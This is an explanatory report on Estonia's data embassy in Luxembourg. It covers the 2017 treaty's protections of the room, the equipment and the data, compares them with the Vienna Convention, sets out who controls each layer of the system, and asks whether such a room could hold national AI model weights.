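# Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg and the custody of national AI model weights abroad

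## What Estonia keeps in Luxembourg, and why

A state that keeps its registers only in digital form can lose them if it loses the data centres that hold them. Estonia, a Baltic country of 1.3 million people with a 294-kilometre border with Russia, has chosen to take that risk. Under its policy of paperless government, the land register exists only as electronic data, and only the electronic version has value as evidence, according to the Estonian government's account in the OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*. Estonia therefore keeps copies of its most important databases in a server room it rents in a state-owned data centre in Luxembourg. Under an agreement the two countries signed on 20 June 2017, Luxembourg's officials may not search the room or seize its contents, and they need Estonia's approval to enter it except in an emergency.

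Estonian officials call the room a data embassy. Strictly, a data embassy is a server room abroad that holds a state's data and that the host country has agreed, by treaty or law, not to enter, search or seize. The state whose data are in the room is the guest state, and the state where the room is located is the host state. Journalists often write "digital embassy" for the same thing, but that term better fits a wider arrangement that can also run live services or AI workloads from abroad. Estonia had both arrangements in mind from the start. An abstract by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), describes the Luxembourg centre as a place to host and run critical datasets and services. So far the centre has mainly held copies.

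When Estonia regained independence in 1991 after five decades of Soviet rule, the new government used surviving paper archives to establish who its citizens were and return land to its rightful owners. Taavi Kotka recalled this as the government's chief information officer, in his foreword to *Implementation of the Virtual Data Embassy Solution*, a report by the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and Microsoft on a 2014 cloud trial. If the government had to rebuild the state again, it would have no such archive to go back to unless a copy of the data had survived somewhere out of reach.

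### From the 2007 attacks to the trial with Microsoft

In April 2007, during a political dispute with Moscow, attackers knocked scores of Estonian websites offline, including those of the parliament, ministries, banks, newspapers and broadcasters. The attack lasted two weeks according to *Estonia to open world's first virtual data embassy* (Kalantar, 2017), or 22 days according to *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026). Estonia blamed Russia, and the Kremlin denied involvement. At one point the country cut itself off from the wider internet, which left people abroad unable to reach its government services.

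The Estonian government traces the data embassy to this episode, but a copy of the data abroad is a remedy for a worse event. The attackers blocked access to services, and none of these accounts mentions them destroying or altering a register. Toomas Vaks worked for one of the banks under attack and later headed cyber security at the state's information system authority. He told de Pommereau (2017), in *World's first 'data embassy'*, that he had asked himself at the time what would happen if the conflict escalated and someone occupied the country again.

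Estonia already had copies abroad by then. From about 2005, officials had saved registers to hard drives and sent them to Estonian embassies by diplomatic bag. Kolessova (2023) learned this from interviews with people who had worked on the project, for the master's thesis *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative*. But a drive sent by bag is out of date when it arrives, embassies are short of space, and their staff might not be able to maintain servers or defend them against an attack.

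In 2013 the government began to look for something better. In Postimees' *Estonia to establish digital embassies*, a newspaper report from the early debate, Kotka mentions occupation only as an extreme and theoretical case. Jaan Priisalu, who then ran the information system authority, described three versions of the idea. At the least, the state would keep spare copies somewhere else. A more ambitious version would let it start its databases from those copies, and in the fullest version the whole system would run abroad all the time. Priisalu also gave a military argument. An occupier wants to replace a country's institutions with its own, so a state that can keep operating after an invasion denies the invader that goal and makes the attempt more politically damaging. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the fuller versions of the plan, because a government can't keep operating with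 a spare copy that nobody can run.

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made the threat seem less theoretical, and Estonians began to discuss publicly how to preserve the state's data and keep it available. Under a new government cloud policy, Estonia would run its own cloud at home and keep copies under its full control abroad, either in its embassies or in allied states' data centres. It would also put less sensitive material in the public cloud, meaning computing capacity that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent to anyone. Officials called this last part the "virtual data embassy".

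Before it stored data in Luxembourg, Estonia tested hosting government websites in the cloud. In September 2014 it began a three-month research project with Microsoft, in which they moved two websites whose content was already public to Microsoft's Azure cloud: the president's site and the State Gazette, the official electronic publication of Estonia's laws. RIK, the state's registers agency, reports in *The Electronic State Gazette was moved temporarily to the Cloud* that the team ran stress tests and checked that people could still publish and search legal acts while the Gazette ran from the cloud.

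The trial went well enough technically. The team reported that migrating the sites was relatively straightforward, and that Estonian law allowed it with limited exceptions, chiefly for data belonging to critical services. It also found that copying services to the cloud does not fully protect them, because they still fail if the systems that check people's digital identity stay in Estonia and fail. The legal side was less settled. The arrangement involved Estonia, the cloud company and the country where that company has its headquarters, and nobody had yet tested whether international law would protect the data from a disclosure order.

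Siim Sikkut, who succeeded Kotka as the government's chief information officer, told Talmazan, in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*, that Estonia wanted full jurisdiction over its data and that "no private cloud partner can really do that". One of Kolessova's interviewees warned that larger countries could use ownership of the data to manipulate a small one. But the project team had always meant commercial clouds to complement a room under state control, and Cerulus and O'Regan report that in 2026 the government was building secure applications on Azure and Amazon Web Services alongside a platform of its own.

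### The agreement and the competing dates

Estonia first considered the United Kingdom for the room, but technical and bureaucratic complications slowed that project until it lapsed, according to one of Kolessova's interviewees. Luxembourg owned data centres certified at Tier 4, the highest grade for fault tolerance, while Estonia had none. It was also far enough away. A former chief architect of Estonia's systems cited a standard distance of 250 kilometres between a main site and its backup, which is hard to meet within Estonia without building near the Russian border or on an island. Luxembourg was also willing to promise immunity, and Estonian officials told de Pommereau that it responded fastest and most enthusiastically of the governments they had approached.

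Luxembourg had its own reasons for hosting the data embassy. Its government had adopted a strategy in 2014 to make the country a European centre of digital trust, and it already hosted data centres for international organisations. Ministers pointed out in the parliamentary file on the agreement, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), that Estonia's would be the first for a foreign state.

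Estonia made a separate agreement with Luxembourg rather than rely on existing diplomatic law to protect its servers. The Vienna Convention of 1961, which sets the protections of embassies, might have covered them, but no court had ruled on the question. Laura Kask, the chief legal officer in the office of Estonia's chief information officer, explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court.

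The two countries' ministries signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 November 2016. The prime ministers, Jüri Ratas for Estonia and Xavier Bettel for Luxembourg, signed the agreement on 20 June 2017, and a lease and a service agreement followed in October. Luxembourg's Council of State, which reviews bills, raised no objection to the substance and objected only to the English title. The Luxembourg parliament approved the agreement by 58 votes to 2 on 14 November 2017. Estonia's bill passed its first reading on 20 February 2018, according to Eesti.ca (2018), and parliament adopted the ratification act later that year, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*.

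The opening was also delayed. In October 2017 Marten Kaevats, a government adviser, gave the date as 1 January 2018, according to Euronews (2017). By the first reading in Tallinn, officials expected to finish construction in June 2018. Kolessova dates the official opening to 2018. Talmazan reported that the first four databases, including the land and business registers, moved to Luxembourg in early June 2019 and that six more would follow by September. Both can be right if the room was ready some months before the databases arrived.

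People date the "first data embassy" differently because it was set up in stages. Those who say 2015 mean the start of the project, as dated by e-Estonia, the country's official showcase for its digital services. The agreement was signed and Luxembourg voted on it in 2017, and Estonia ratified it and the embassy officially opened in 2018. Estonia's core registers probably gained a protected copy abroad in 2019. Microsoft's *Groundbreaking project assesses public cloud for a more resilient Estonia* (2015) added to the confusion by applying the term to the cloud trial, which was not a data embassy on the stricter definition because no host state had promised to leave those servers alone.

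### What is in the room, and what it costs

The number of databases was ten from early on. A factsheet from e-Estonia (2020) names them all, and they fall into rough groups:

- **Land and companies:** the electronic land register, the land cadastre and the business register.
- **People:** the population register and the register of identity documents.
- **Public money:** the treasury's information system, the register of taxable persons and the national pension insurance register.
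- **Law:** the State Gazette and e-file, the system that the courts use.

A government could use these to show who its citizens are, what they own, what they owe or are due, and which laws apply to them. Estonia had to piece together the same information from paper in 1991. Patient records are not on the list, although de Pommereau reported before the signing that they would be included. Depending on the database, some copies may be updated in real time and others are periodic backups.

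Reports from 2026 suggest a larger collection. Cerulus and O'Regan write that the room holds, in effect, a copy of all Estonia's official documents, from population and land registers to the legal codes, but this is the journalists' own wording, and each example they give was already among the ten. Allan Allmere, an adviser at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, told them that the first task had been to avoid losing the state's data. Work has begun on the next task, which is to keep the state's services running from abroad in a crisis.

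The room is cheap for state infrastructure. At the bill's first reading, the Estonian government expected to spend €1 million on setup and an average of €236,000 a year on rent and data links, or about €2.2 million over five years, according to ERR News' *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu*. The European Regional Development Fund was to cover 85 per cent. Talmazan's 2019 figure of €200,000 to €300,000 a year in payments to Luxembourg fits that estimate. The first contract ran for five years, and the two governments had extended it by early 2023.

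A spokeswoman for the Estonian economics ministry told Kalantar that the room would have no staff and no direct link to the country's real embassy, which covered Luxembourg from Brussels. The agreement gives no privileges to any person, and Luxembourg's government does not consider the room legally an embassy.

### Inviolability, immunity and model weights

Like an embassy, the room is inviolable. In diplomatic law, this means that the host state must not enter, search or seize it, and inviolability also includes any duty the host accepts to protect the place against others. A Luxembourg police officer with a valid search warrant for the rest of the building still may not enter Estonia's room.

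Immunity from legal process protects property from court orders. If a company won a judgment against Estonia and asked a Luxembourg court to seize Estonian assets to pay the debt, the court could not seize the data embassy's servers, even if they were the most valuable things Estonia owned in the country.

Estonia wanted these protections for registers, but servers can also store model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. Most users, including governments, do not have a copy of the weights. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and get answers for as long as that company is willing and allowed to provide them.

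A ministry that relies on a foreign model can therefore lose it in two ways. An invader can seize the data centres and cables through which officials reach it, which is the danger Estonia had in mind for its registers. The supplier can also withdraw it, by its own choice or on the orders of the supplier state, the country whose law governs the company. A government that fears both may want a national copy, a set of the weights held on its behalf so that it can keep using the model if its normal access ends. The question is whether a room like the one in Luxembourg could keep that copy out of reach of both an invader and the supplier.

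## What the agreement protects: the room, the machines and the data

The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* has ten short articles. It entered into force on 16 May 2018, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Välislepingu jõustumine* (2018). The first databases arrived about a year later, so the treaty protected them from the start.

Five of the agreement's articles set out what Luxembourg must leave alone. Article 1 defines the protected things, Article 3 covers the room, Article 5 covers the machines and software licences, and Article 6 covers the data and communications. Article 7 limits what Estonia may do there. The other five articles deal with the lease, the guarding of the room, disputes, amendments and termination.

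Each protection applies to something the agreement defines. The "premises" are a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for hosting Estonian data, systems and equipment, so their inviolability does not extend to the rest of the building. The "equipment and licences" are assets that Estonia owns and uses to store its data, and the two governments' IT authorities have to agree on them. The "data and information systems" are whatever Estonia stores on that equipment.

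Luxembourg's government told parliament that it had drawn heavily on the Vienna Convention for these protections. The two treaties compare as follows:

| Matter | 2017 agreement | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Article 3: host's officials need approval, which they may presume in a fire or similar emergency | Article 22: host's agents need the consent of the head of mission, with no emergency exception |
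| Search and seizure | Articles 3 and 5: room exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution; equipment and licences immune from every form of legal process | Article 22: premises and the property in them immune from search, requisition, attachment and execution |
| Records | Article 6: all data stored in the room are inviolable archives of the Republic of Estonia | Article 24: archives and documents of the mission are inviolable at any time, wherever they are |
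| Communications | Article 6: any code or encryption, and couriers | Article 27: codes, ciphers and couriers; a radio transmitter only with the host's consent |
| Misuse | Article 7: no use incompatible with the agreement's purpose or international law | Article 41: no use incompatible with the functions of a mission or international law |
| People | No immunity | Articles 29 and 31: diplomats immune from arrest and criminal prosecution |
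| After a break | Article 10: handover to Estonia's representative after termination | Article 45: host must protect premises, property and archives, even in armed conflict |

### The room and the fire exception

The first paragraph of Article 3 exempts the room from search, requisition, attachment and execution, the same four acts as in Article 22 of the Vienna Convention. Requisition is the taking of property for public use, as when an army takes over a building in wartime. Attachment freezes property while a claim is pending, so that something is left to pay the claimant if the claim succeeds. Execution is the seizure or sale of property to satisfy a judgment.

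Under the second paragraph, no Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative, the person or body that Estonia has named to Luxembourg for this purpose. The clause covers only officials and others who exercise public authority, although Luxembourg's government, in explaining the bill to the Chambre des Députés, the country's parliament, wrote that nobody could enter without Estonia's authorisation. To keep out anyone else, such as a burglar, Estonia has to rely on Luxembourg's criminal law and on Luxembourg's duty under Article 4 to guard the room.

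Officials could also try to read the servers without entering the room. The ban on entry does not clearly cover that, but the exemption from search does, and Article 6 protects the data separately. Austria's government took a similar view of embassies in a 2024 position paper, concluding that the Vienna Convention also prohibits remote access to computers inside a mission without consent (reproduced in the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit's *Diplomatic and consular law*). There is little practical opportunity for remote access in any case. Luxembourg officials told a parliamentary committee in October 2017 that the centre would have no link to the internet, according to the minutes in the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023).

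Estonia accepted less protection from entry during a fire than a real embassy has. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has no emergency exception, so firefighters need the head of mission's consent even if the building is burning. The 2017 agreement is closer to Article 31 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which lets officials assume consent to enter a consulate "in case of fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action". Under the agreement, Estonia's approval "shall be presumed" if there is a fire, or if "other emergencies" call for protective action at once and might put safety at risk.

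"Emergencies" is a lower threshold than "disaster", but the 2017 text adds the condition about safety. A battery fire would meet both tests. A cooling failure that threatened only Estonia's disks might not, because it is unclear whether the danger must be to people.

Such an exception makes sense for a room without staff. An embassy normally has someone who can let the fire brigade in or refuse it entry, but here the copy could burn while Luxembourg tried to reach an official in Tallinn. A host acting in bad faith could invoke an emergency to get inside, but it would still have no right to examine or copy anything, because the exception applies only to entry and the bans on searching the room and its archives have no emergency exception. The agreement does not specify what happens if Estonia's representative can be reached and refuses entry. The word "presumed" suggests that an express refusal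 would prevail, though Luxembourg could argue that it also has to protect the rest of the building.

### The machines and the software licences

Under Article 5, the equipment and licences that Estonia installs in the room are immune from every form of legal process. Unlike inviolability, immunity applies only where there is some link to legal proceedings. Raab-Gray and Marelli draw this distinction in *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025), when discussing the agreement that their employer, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), signed with Luxembourg in 2022.

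Article 3 bars soldiers from carrying a server away while it is in the room. Article 5 alone would therefore not be enough, since the soldiers would not be acting on a court order. Article 5 adds protection against orders that a court could enforce without sending anyone inside, such as an injunction forbidding Estonia to move its servers or use a disputed program.

The definition of equipment covers assets that Estonia owns, so a server that Estonia rents from a supplier may fall outside it. Article 5 provides that equipment installed by Estonia "shall be regarded as assets of the Republic of Estonia". This might bring a rented server within the definition, but an arbitrator could read it as applying only to equipment that already meets the definition. The room's inviolability would protect the server either way, but Estonia is still safer buying its hardware.

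Luxembourg later accepted wider wording from the ICRC. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, the ICRC modelled its definitions on Estonia's. The ICRC version, however, has no ownership condition and lists the covered items, including servers, racks, routers, cabling and virtual machines. It also refers to storing and processing data, while Estonia's definition of equipment mentions only storage. Estonia may still be able to run systems in Luxembourg, because its agreement is about hosting "information systems" as well as data, and it would be odd if Estonia could store a system there but never start it. But the mention of storage alone could support a narrower reading.

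Article 5 also prevents a court from seizing the state's software licences. This matters because a restored database is of little use if the state has lost the right to run the software that reads it. The article does not prevent a software company from ending a contract under its terms, because declining to renew a licence is not legal process.

### The data as archives

Under Article 6, all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room count as archives of the Republic of Estonia and are inviolable. The two governments needed to write this down because the equivalent rule for embassies, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, protects only the archives and documents "of the mission", which do not include a population register maintained by a ministry in Tallinn.

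British judges ran into that limit in the Bancoult case, which involved a US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks. The UK Supreme Court allowed the cable as evidence in 2018, in part because nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the London embassy's archive rather than from another part of the US government. Dominelli uses the case in *Internet and eDiplomacy* to examine the host state's duties under Articles 24 and 27. If even a cable written in an embassy can fall outside the embassy's archive, a land register is unlikely to count as part of one. Estonia and Luxembourg avoided the problem by agreeing to treat the data as archives of the Estonian state.

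Their wording also avoids arguments about what counts as an archive. It covers "all" data and systems in the room, so a court need not decide whether a live database is a document or a program is a record. Electronic form was probably not an obstacle under the older law either. The International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit treats electronic and paper correspondence alike, and *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, a book chapter on espionage and diplomatic law, concludes that Articles 24 and 27 apply online between the sending and receiving states.

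In one respect, the 2017 agreement gives Estonia less protection than an embassy has. An embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are, but the agreement classes data as archives when Estonia stores them "in the premises". A disk that an engineer takes to a repair shop across town may therefore lose that protection, and Estonia would then have to argue that the disk was part of its protected communications.

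Luxembourg must treat those communications as it treats a diplomatic mission's, and may not censor or restrict them. If an event outside either state's control interrupts the room's connections, Luxembourg must give the room the same priority as missions. Estonia may use any code or encryption. It may also send and receive material by diplomatic courier, much as it did when it mailed hard drives to its embassies. Unlike Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the agreement does not require the host's consent for a radio transmitter. The protection extends to storage devices. The agreement lists magnetic tapes, optical disks and diskettes only as examples, so modern drives are covered too.

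For a state that encrypts its backups, the right to use any encryption may matter more than the ban on searches. If Luxembourg broke its promise and took the disks, it would still have no legal basis for demanding that Estonia unlock them.

### Misuse, and people without immunity

Under Article 7, Estonia may not use the room in any way incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. The article follows Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, except that use must be compatible with hosting Estonian data and systems rather than with the functions of a mission. Launching a cyberattack from the servers would clearly breach it. Renting spare capacity to a private company probably would too, and Luxembourg officials told the parliamentary committee that private companies could not have this privilege.

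Luxembourg can't check whether Estonia is misusing the room, because its officials can't go in. Host states have the same difficulty with embassies, but the Vienna Convention lets them declare a diplomat *persona non grata* without giving reasons, and the sending state must then recall that person. This remedy doesn't work for a server room, which has no diplomats. If Luxembourg suspected misuse, it could raise the matter with Estonia, go to arbitration or give notice to end the agreement. Under Article 7, believing that Estonia has broken the rules doesn't entitle Luxembourg to enter the room.

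The agreement gives no immunity to any person, so Luxembourg could arrest and prosecute an Estonian engineer who assaulted someone in the corridor during a maintenance visit. Police could also detain an engineer on the way to the room, which in a crisis might delay a restart even if nobody touched a server. It is less clear whether couriers are immune. The Vienna Convention protects diplomatic couriers from arrest, and Estonia could argue that treating the room's communications like a mission's extends this protection to its couriers. Luxembourg could cite its own statement to parliament that the agreement contains no privileges for natural persons.

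### A creditor asks for the servers

Suppose a construction company wins a €20 million judgment against Estonia and Estonia does not pay. The company persuades a Luxembourg court to recognise the judgment and then asks it to seize the servers in the data embassy.

Article 5 defeats the request because it makes the servers immune from every form of legal process, with no exception for commercial debts. The judge does not have to consider what the servers do or whether Estonia is behaving badly. Luxembourg published the law approving the agreement in its official journal on 6 December 2017, so Estonia's lawyers can cite the text directly in court.

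If the judge mistakenly granted the order, Article 3 would still prevent the bailiff from entering without Estonia's approval, because a bailiff exercises public authority. If the company instead asked for a copy of the data, perhaps to trace Estonian assets, Article 6 would bar that too. Estonia would still owe the debt, and the company could pursue other Estonian property in Luxembourg, such as the bank account of a commercial venture.

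The same clauses also exempt the room from attachment and execution. Estonia doesn't own the room, but someone with a claim against the data centre's owner still couldn't seize it. Luxembourg couldn't hold the servers as security for unpaid rent either, and would have to take the dispute to arbitration.

Without the treaty, Estonia could probably still block a seizure of its servers, but it would have more to prove. Under the ordinary law of state immunity, a court may not seize a foreign state's property just because the state has lost a case. In a 2012 dispute between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice described what else is required. The state must be using the property for commercial or other non-government purposes, have expressly consented to the seizure, or have set the property aside to pay the claim. Servers that hold a backup of the population register are in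 government use. A 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity also lists a state's archives, unless they are for sale, among the property that courts may not treat as commercial.

The creditor could still argue that charging companies for extracts from a register is a commercial use. It might also have a contract in which Estonia waived its immunity, as states often do when they borrow, and claim that the waiver counts as consent. It could ask the court to freeze the servers while considering these arguments. Under the agreement, whether the use is commercial is irrelevant, and a general waiver in a loan contract would be hard to read as the authorised representative's permission for a bailiff to enter a particular room.

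Ordinary immunity also offers little protection outside the courtroom. It does not oblige Luxembourg to guard anything, and its protection against police officers with a search warrant is much less certain than that of Article 3. In the creditor's case, the treaty makes a likely result nearly certain. It adds more protection against officials who act without going to court.

### Why the two states did not rely on the Vienna Convention

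The Convention protects the premises of a mission, meaning buildings or parts of buildings that a state uses for the mission's purposes. Those purposes include representing the state, negotiating with the host government, protecting the state's nationals and reporting home. A room used only to store data serves none of them. Estonia also could not easily have presented the room as an annexe to a nearby embassy, because its embassy was in Brussels.

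In the preamble, Estonia and Luxembourg place their agreement "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention but call the Convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. Luxembourg's government went further when it presented the bill to the Chambre des Députés, writing that the Convention does not apply ("ne s'applique pas").

These positions differ slightly, because a law can be called insufficient whether it doesn't apply at all or applies but leaves gaps. Estonia signed only the softer statement, which suited its wish to keep the question out of court.

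Outside lawyers saw the same risk. Ian Walden, a professor of information law at Queen Mary University of London, told Microsoft that one could read the Convention as supporting data embassies but that the enforceability of its rules was "somewhat doubtful". Lawyers from Baker Botts argue in Bloomberg Law that the treaties on diplomatic and consular premises cover only traditional missions and that relying on them alone would be risky.

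On the day of the vote, Fernand Kartheiser of Luxembourg's ADR party tabled a motion noting that the drafters of the 1961 Convention could not have foreseen digitalisation. He asked the government to seek changes to the relevant conventions internationally and suggested the Estonian agreement as a partial model. A revised convention could protect every data embassy at once, but it would need the consent of many states, while Estonia needed only Luxembourg's consent for its agreement.

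### Is the room Estonian soil?

Officials have often described it that way. "The agreement we have with Luxembourg is that it's our territory, our jurisdiction," Siim Sikkut, then chief information officer, told Talmazan in 2019. He had earlier told New Eastern Europe (2017) that the government wanted Estonia's laws to apply to the data as well. Taimar Peterkop, who then headed the state's information system authority, made the narrower claim to Microsoft that "we have jurisdiction over that data". Luxembourg's government has promoted the idea too, stating on its public website, in *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, that the data centres "constitute sovereign territory of the country that owns the data".

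Nothing in the agreement supports the claim about territory, and no clause transfers land or sovereignty. Luxembourg leases the space to Estonia and undertakes to protect it "within the territory of Luxembourg". International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented by Luxembourg law. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill also took the data centre to be on Luxembourg's territory. It discussed whether supplies to the room would qualify for Luxembourg's diplomatic exemption from value added tax, a question that would be unlikely to arise if the room were in Estonia. The government's 2017 statement to parliament is also better evidence than its promotional page, because the government was explaining the legal effect of a treaty to the people about to vote on it.

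Even if the embassy comparison were exact, the room would still be Luxembourg territory. Yeong Zee Kin, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, points out in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* that embassies "are not pockets of foreign sovereignty". The host state's law applies inside an embassy, subject to a list of privileges, so a visitor who is injured there may have a claim under local law, and staff may not break that law with impunity. Similarly, the host of a data embassy agrees to protect the data and not to access them, but does not agree to let the guest's law replace its own. An earlier publication by the Asian Business Law Institute and Singapore Academy of Law (2024) also defines a data embassy as a place within the host state's territory.

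If someone stole a disk from the room, the theft would be a crime in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's courts would try the thief. But Luxembourg's police would need Estonia's approval to examine the room, and Estonia's police would have no power to make an arrest there. Yeong notes that if the host country stays out, the guest country has to investigate incidents involving its data, which is hard to do from abroad.

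Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the diplomacy training organisation DiploFoundation, objects to the word "embassy". In a blog post summarised in Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, he argues that an embassy represents a country, negotiates for it and deals with the society around it, and that a protected data vault does none of this. He traces Estonia's project to the fear of losing the national archives, as happened in 1940 when the Soviet authorities seized records. He thinks the wrong label misleads the public and confuses policy, and he suggests replacements such as "diplomatic enclave" and "diplomatic sanctuary". "Sanctuary" is closer to what Luxembourg promised, since "enclave" could easily revive the idea that the data centre is on foreign soil.

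Sikkut's phrase is half right. Estonia can make laws about its own registers wherever the copies are, and it can bind the officials who handle them. Luxembourg has agreed not to use its powers of search and seizure in the room. Together these give Estonia most of the control that people mean by jurisdiction over data, but they do not make the room Estonian territory.

### What the scholars call it

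Legal writers agree that Estonia's protection rests on a bilateral treaty, but they differ on how much diplomatic law also applies. Robinson, Kask and Krimmer (2019), in *The Estonian Data Embassy and the Applicability of the Vienna Convention*, classify the room as a government-operated data centre outside the traditional diplomatic mission. They ask whether the Convention's protections can cover state data or whether the framework needs updating, and describe their analysis as early. Kask had worked on the project for the Estonian government, so the paper is a valuable guide to Estonia's legal thinking but not an independent assessment of it.

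Mando Rachovitsa's abstract, in Legal Theory Blog, describes a "*sui generis* bilateral treaty regime which assigns diplomatic status to the data centre". *Sui generis*, meaning of its own kind, fits the agreement well. "Diplomatic status" is accurate if it means protections of a diplomatic kind that the treaty creates, but not if it means that the room has the status of a mission. The agreement treats the room like a diplomatic mission only for communications. For everything else it lists particular protections, some weaker than an embassy's, and Luxembourg's government denied that the centre was an embassy.

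*Beyond Borders*, a preprint on data embassies for African states, gives the Convention more weight, describing Estonia's model as anchored in it and reinforced by bilateral agreements. In Luxembourg, however, the protection comes from the bilateral agreement, which the Convention inspired. Austria's 2024 position paper is less definite. It lists a "data embassy" beside diplomatic missions among the places whose computers enjoy inviolability, but attributes that protection to treaty or customary law "as applicable". Just Security includes diplomatic law among the topics on which Austria offers a new perspective or enters a debate that has barely begun, so this one government's paper is weak evidence of a general rule.

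The text and the parliamentary file favour the narrower view, that Estonia has the protections the agreement lists but no general diplomatic status. The difference would matter if the two states broke off relations. Article 45 of the Vienna Convention requires a host to keep respecting and protecting a mission's premises, property and archives after a break in relations, even during an armed conflict, and lets the departing state entrust them to a third state that the host accepts. The 2017 agreement has no such clause. Arbitrators might use the Convention to interpret an unclear word, since the preamble refers to its spirit, but they would have trouble importing a whole article that the parties left out. If Luxembourg was right in 2017 that the Convention does not apply, Estonia could not use Article 45 to entrust the servers to a third state such as Finland, and would have to rely on the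 handover that Article 10 of the agreement requires after termination.

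## Who controls the building, the machines and the keys

Luxembourg has promised to stay out of Estonia's server room, but it controls the front door and the electricity, cooling and underground cables that the room depends on. e-Estonia describes the data embassy as "fully under the control of Estonia", which is true only of the servers and what runs on them.

| Layer | Who controls it | What is public |
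|---|---|---|
| Building | Luxembourg | Accounts of the location differ |
| Power and cooling | Luxembourg | Tier IV rating |
| Network links | Luxembourg can cut the lines on its territory; Estonia controls its equipment in the room | A budget for data links, but no carriers or routes |
| Locked room | Estonia decides who enters; Luxembourg controls the way to the door | The treaty's rules on access |
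| Servers | Estonia | Ownership, but no inventory |
| Software | Estonian agencies, using private companies' products | Names of five companies |
| Encryption keys | Presumably Estonia | Neither the holders nor the location |
| Logins | Estonian agencies | The agencies' roles, but no list of people |

### The building and its Tier IV rating

Under Article 2 of the 2017 agreement, Luxembourg provides the room "in full working condition" and gives Estonia's authorised representative access to it. Luxembourg's state IT centre, the Centre des technologies de l'information de l'État (CTIE), is responsible for this. Officials told the parliamentary committee in October 2017 that CTIE had enough capacity, according to the minutes in the Chambre des Députés file. The file does not include the lease or the service agreement, which presumably set practical terms such as how much power Estonia may draw.

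Published accounts disagree about where the building is. Shortly before the signing, de Pommereau placed it in Betzdorf. Kolessova places it in a LuxConnect data centre in Bissen. GovInsider relayed an Estonian broadcaster's report that the location would "remain secret". The plan may have changed after June 2017, or de Pommereau may have confused the site with the European Commission's data centre, which had recently moved to Betzdorf. Luxembourg must supply power and cooling at either address.

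The Tier IV rating comes from the Uptime Institute, a private organisation that grades data centres from I to IV. A Tier I site has a single path for power and cooling, with little backup. Tier II adds spare components, such as an extra chiller. At Tier III, staff can take any one component out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers. At Tier IV, the computers also keep running if any one component or supply path fails without warning. Electricity therefore reaches each server by two separate routes, and if a switchboard on one route burns out, the other carries the load.

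e-Estonia calls this a "Tier 4 level of security", which is misleading. The scale measures how well a building copes with breakdowns. It does not grade the guards or the defences against hackers, and it offers no protection against an operator who switches off both supplies on purpose.

### The machines and the people who run them

Estonia owns the servers, and several of its agencies share the work of running them. According to the government's account for the OECD, the economics ministry is responsible for the project, RIK (the registers agency) builds and operates the technical solution, and the Information System Authority (RIA) handles security and helps design the architecture. The 2017 agreement also names the economics ministry as CTIE's counterpart, although the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs now drafts the state's cybersecurity rules.

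These agencies run the platform, but each register has its own keeper. According to the Estonian government's explanatory memorandum on those rules (Vabariigi Valitsus, 2026), the body in charge of a state database is responsible for managing it lawfully and developing it, but may delegate hosting and processing to another public body or, under contract, to a private company. The people who can log in to the population register may therefore not be the same people who can log in to the land register.

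RIK manages e-file, the land register, the business register and the State Gazette for the justice ministry, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. It also operates the room that holds copies of these databases. This is efficient, but an intruder who stole one administrator's credentials might be able to delete both a register and its backup. Organisations usually guard against this by giving the backup separate accounts and keeping some copies that nobody can overwrite. Estonia has not disclosed whether it does either.

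ERR News reported that the auditors also found significant security deficiencies in several of the ten critical databases, and no legal framework for keeping the databases safe. Estonia later adopted a general regulation on the cybersecurity of state systems in December 2022, which may have addressed part of the criticism.

Private companies supply much of the technology. e-Estonia names Cybernetica, Dell EMC, Ericsson, OpenNode and Telia as partners in developing the government cloud, which the data embassy extends, but does not specify whose products are in the embassy. A supplier can affect the embassy even if none of its staff can log in. Any Dell servers there would keep running if Dell withdrew its support, but Estonia would eventually need another source of spare parts and security updates. If an attacker hid malicious code in a supplier's update, Estonia's own engineers might install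 it.

### How a register gets to Luxembourg

Interviews and official descriptions give the main steps by which data reaches Luxembourg, but no public document describes the whole process. The register's keeper makes a copy in Estonia, periodically or continuously, and sends it over a data link to the Estonian servers in Luxembourg. Kolessova writes that the project required an unprecedented way of synchronising data between two sites. A former government chief information officer told her in 2023 that the procedure for collecting and transferring the data was still not ideal.

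How much data Estonia would lose in a disaster depends on the age of its latest copy. When officials considered keeping backups in ordinary embassies, they had weekly copies in mind, rather than the conventional quarterly or twice-yearly ones. If the last copy of the land register left Tallinn at 2 a.m. and a missile destroyed the data centre at 4 p.m., fourteen hours of property sales would be missing. A continuous copy might be only seconds behind, but it would reproduce a mistaken or malicious deletion just as quickly, so a careful operator also keeps older backups.

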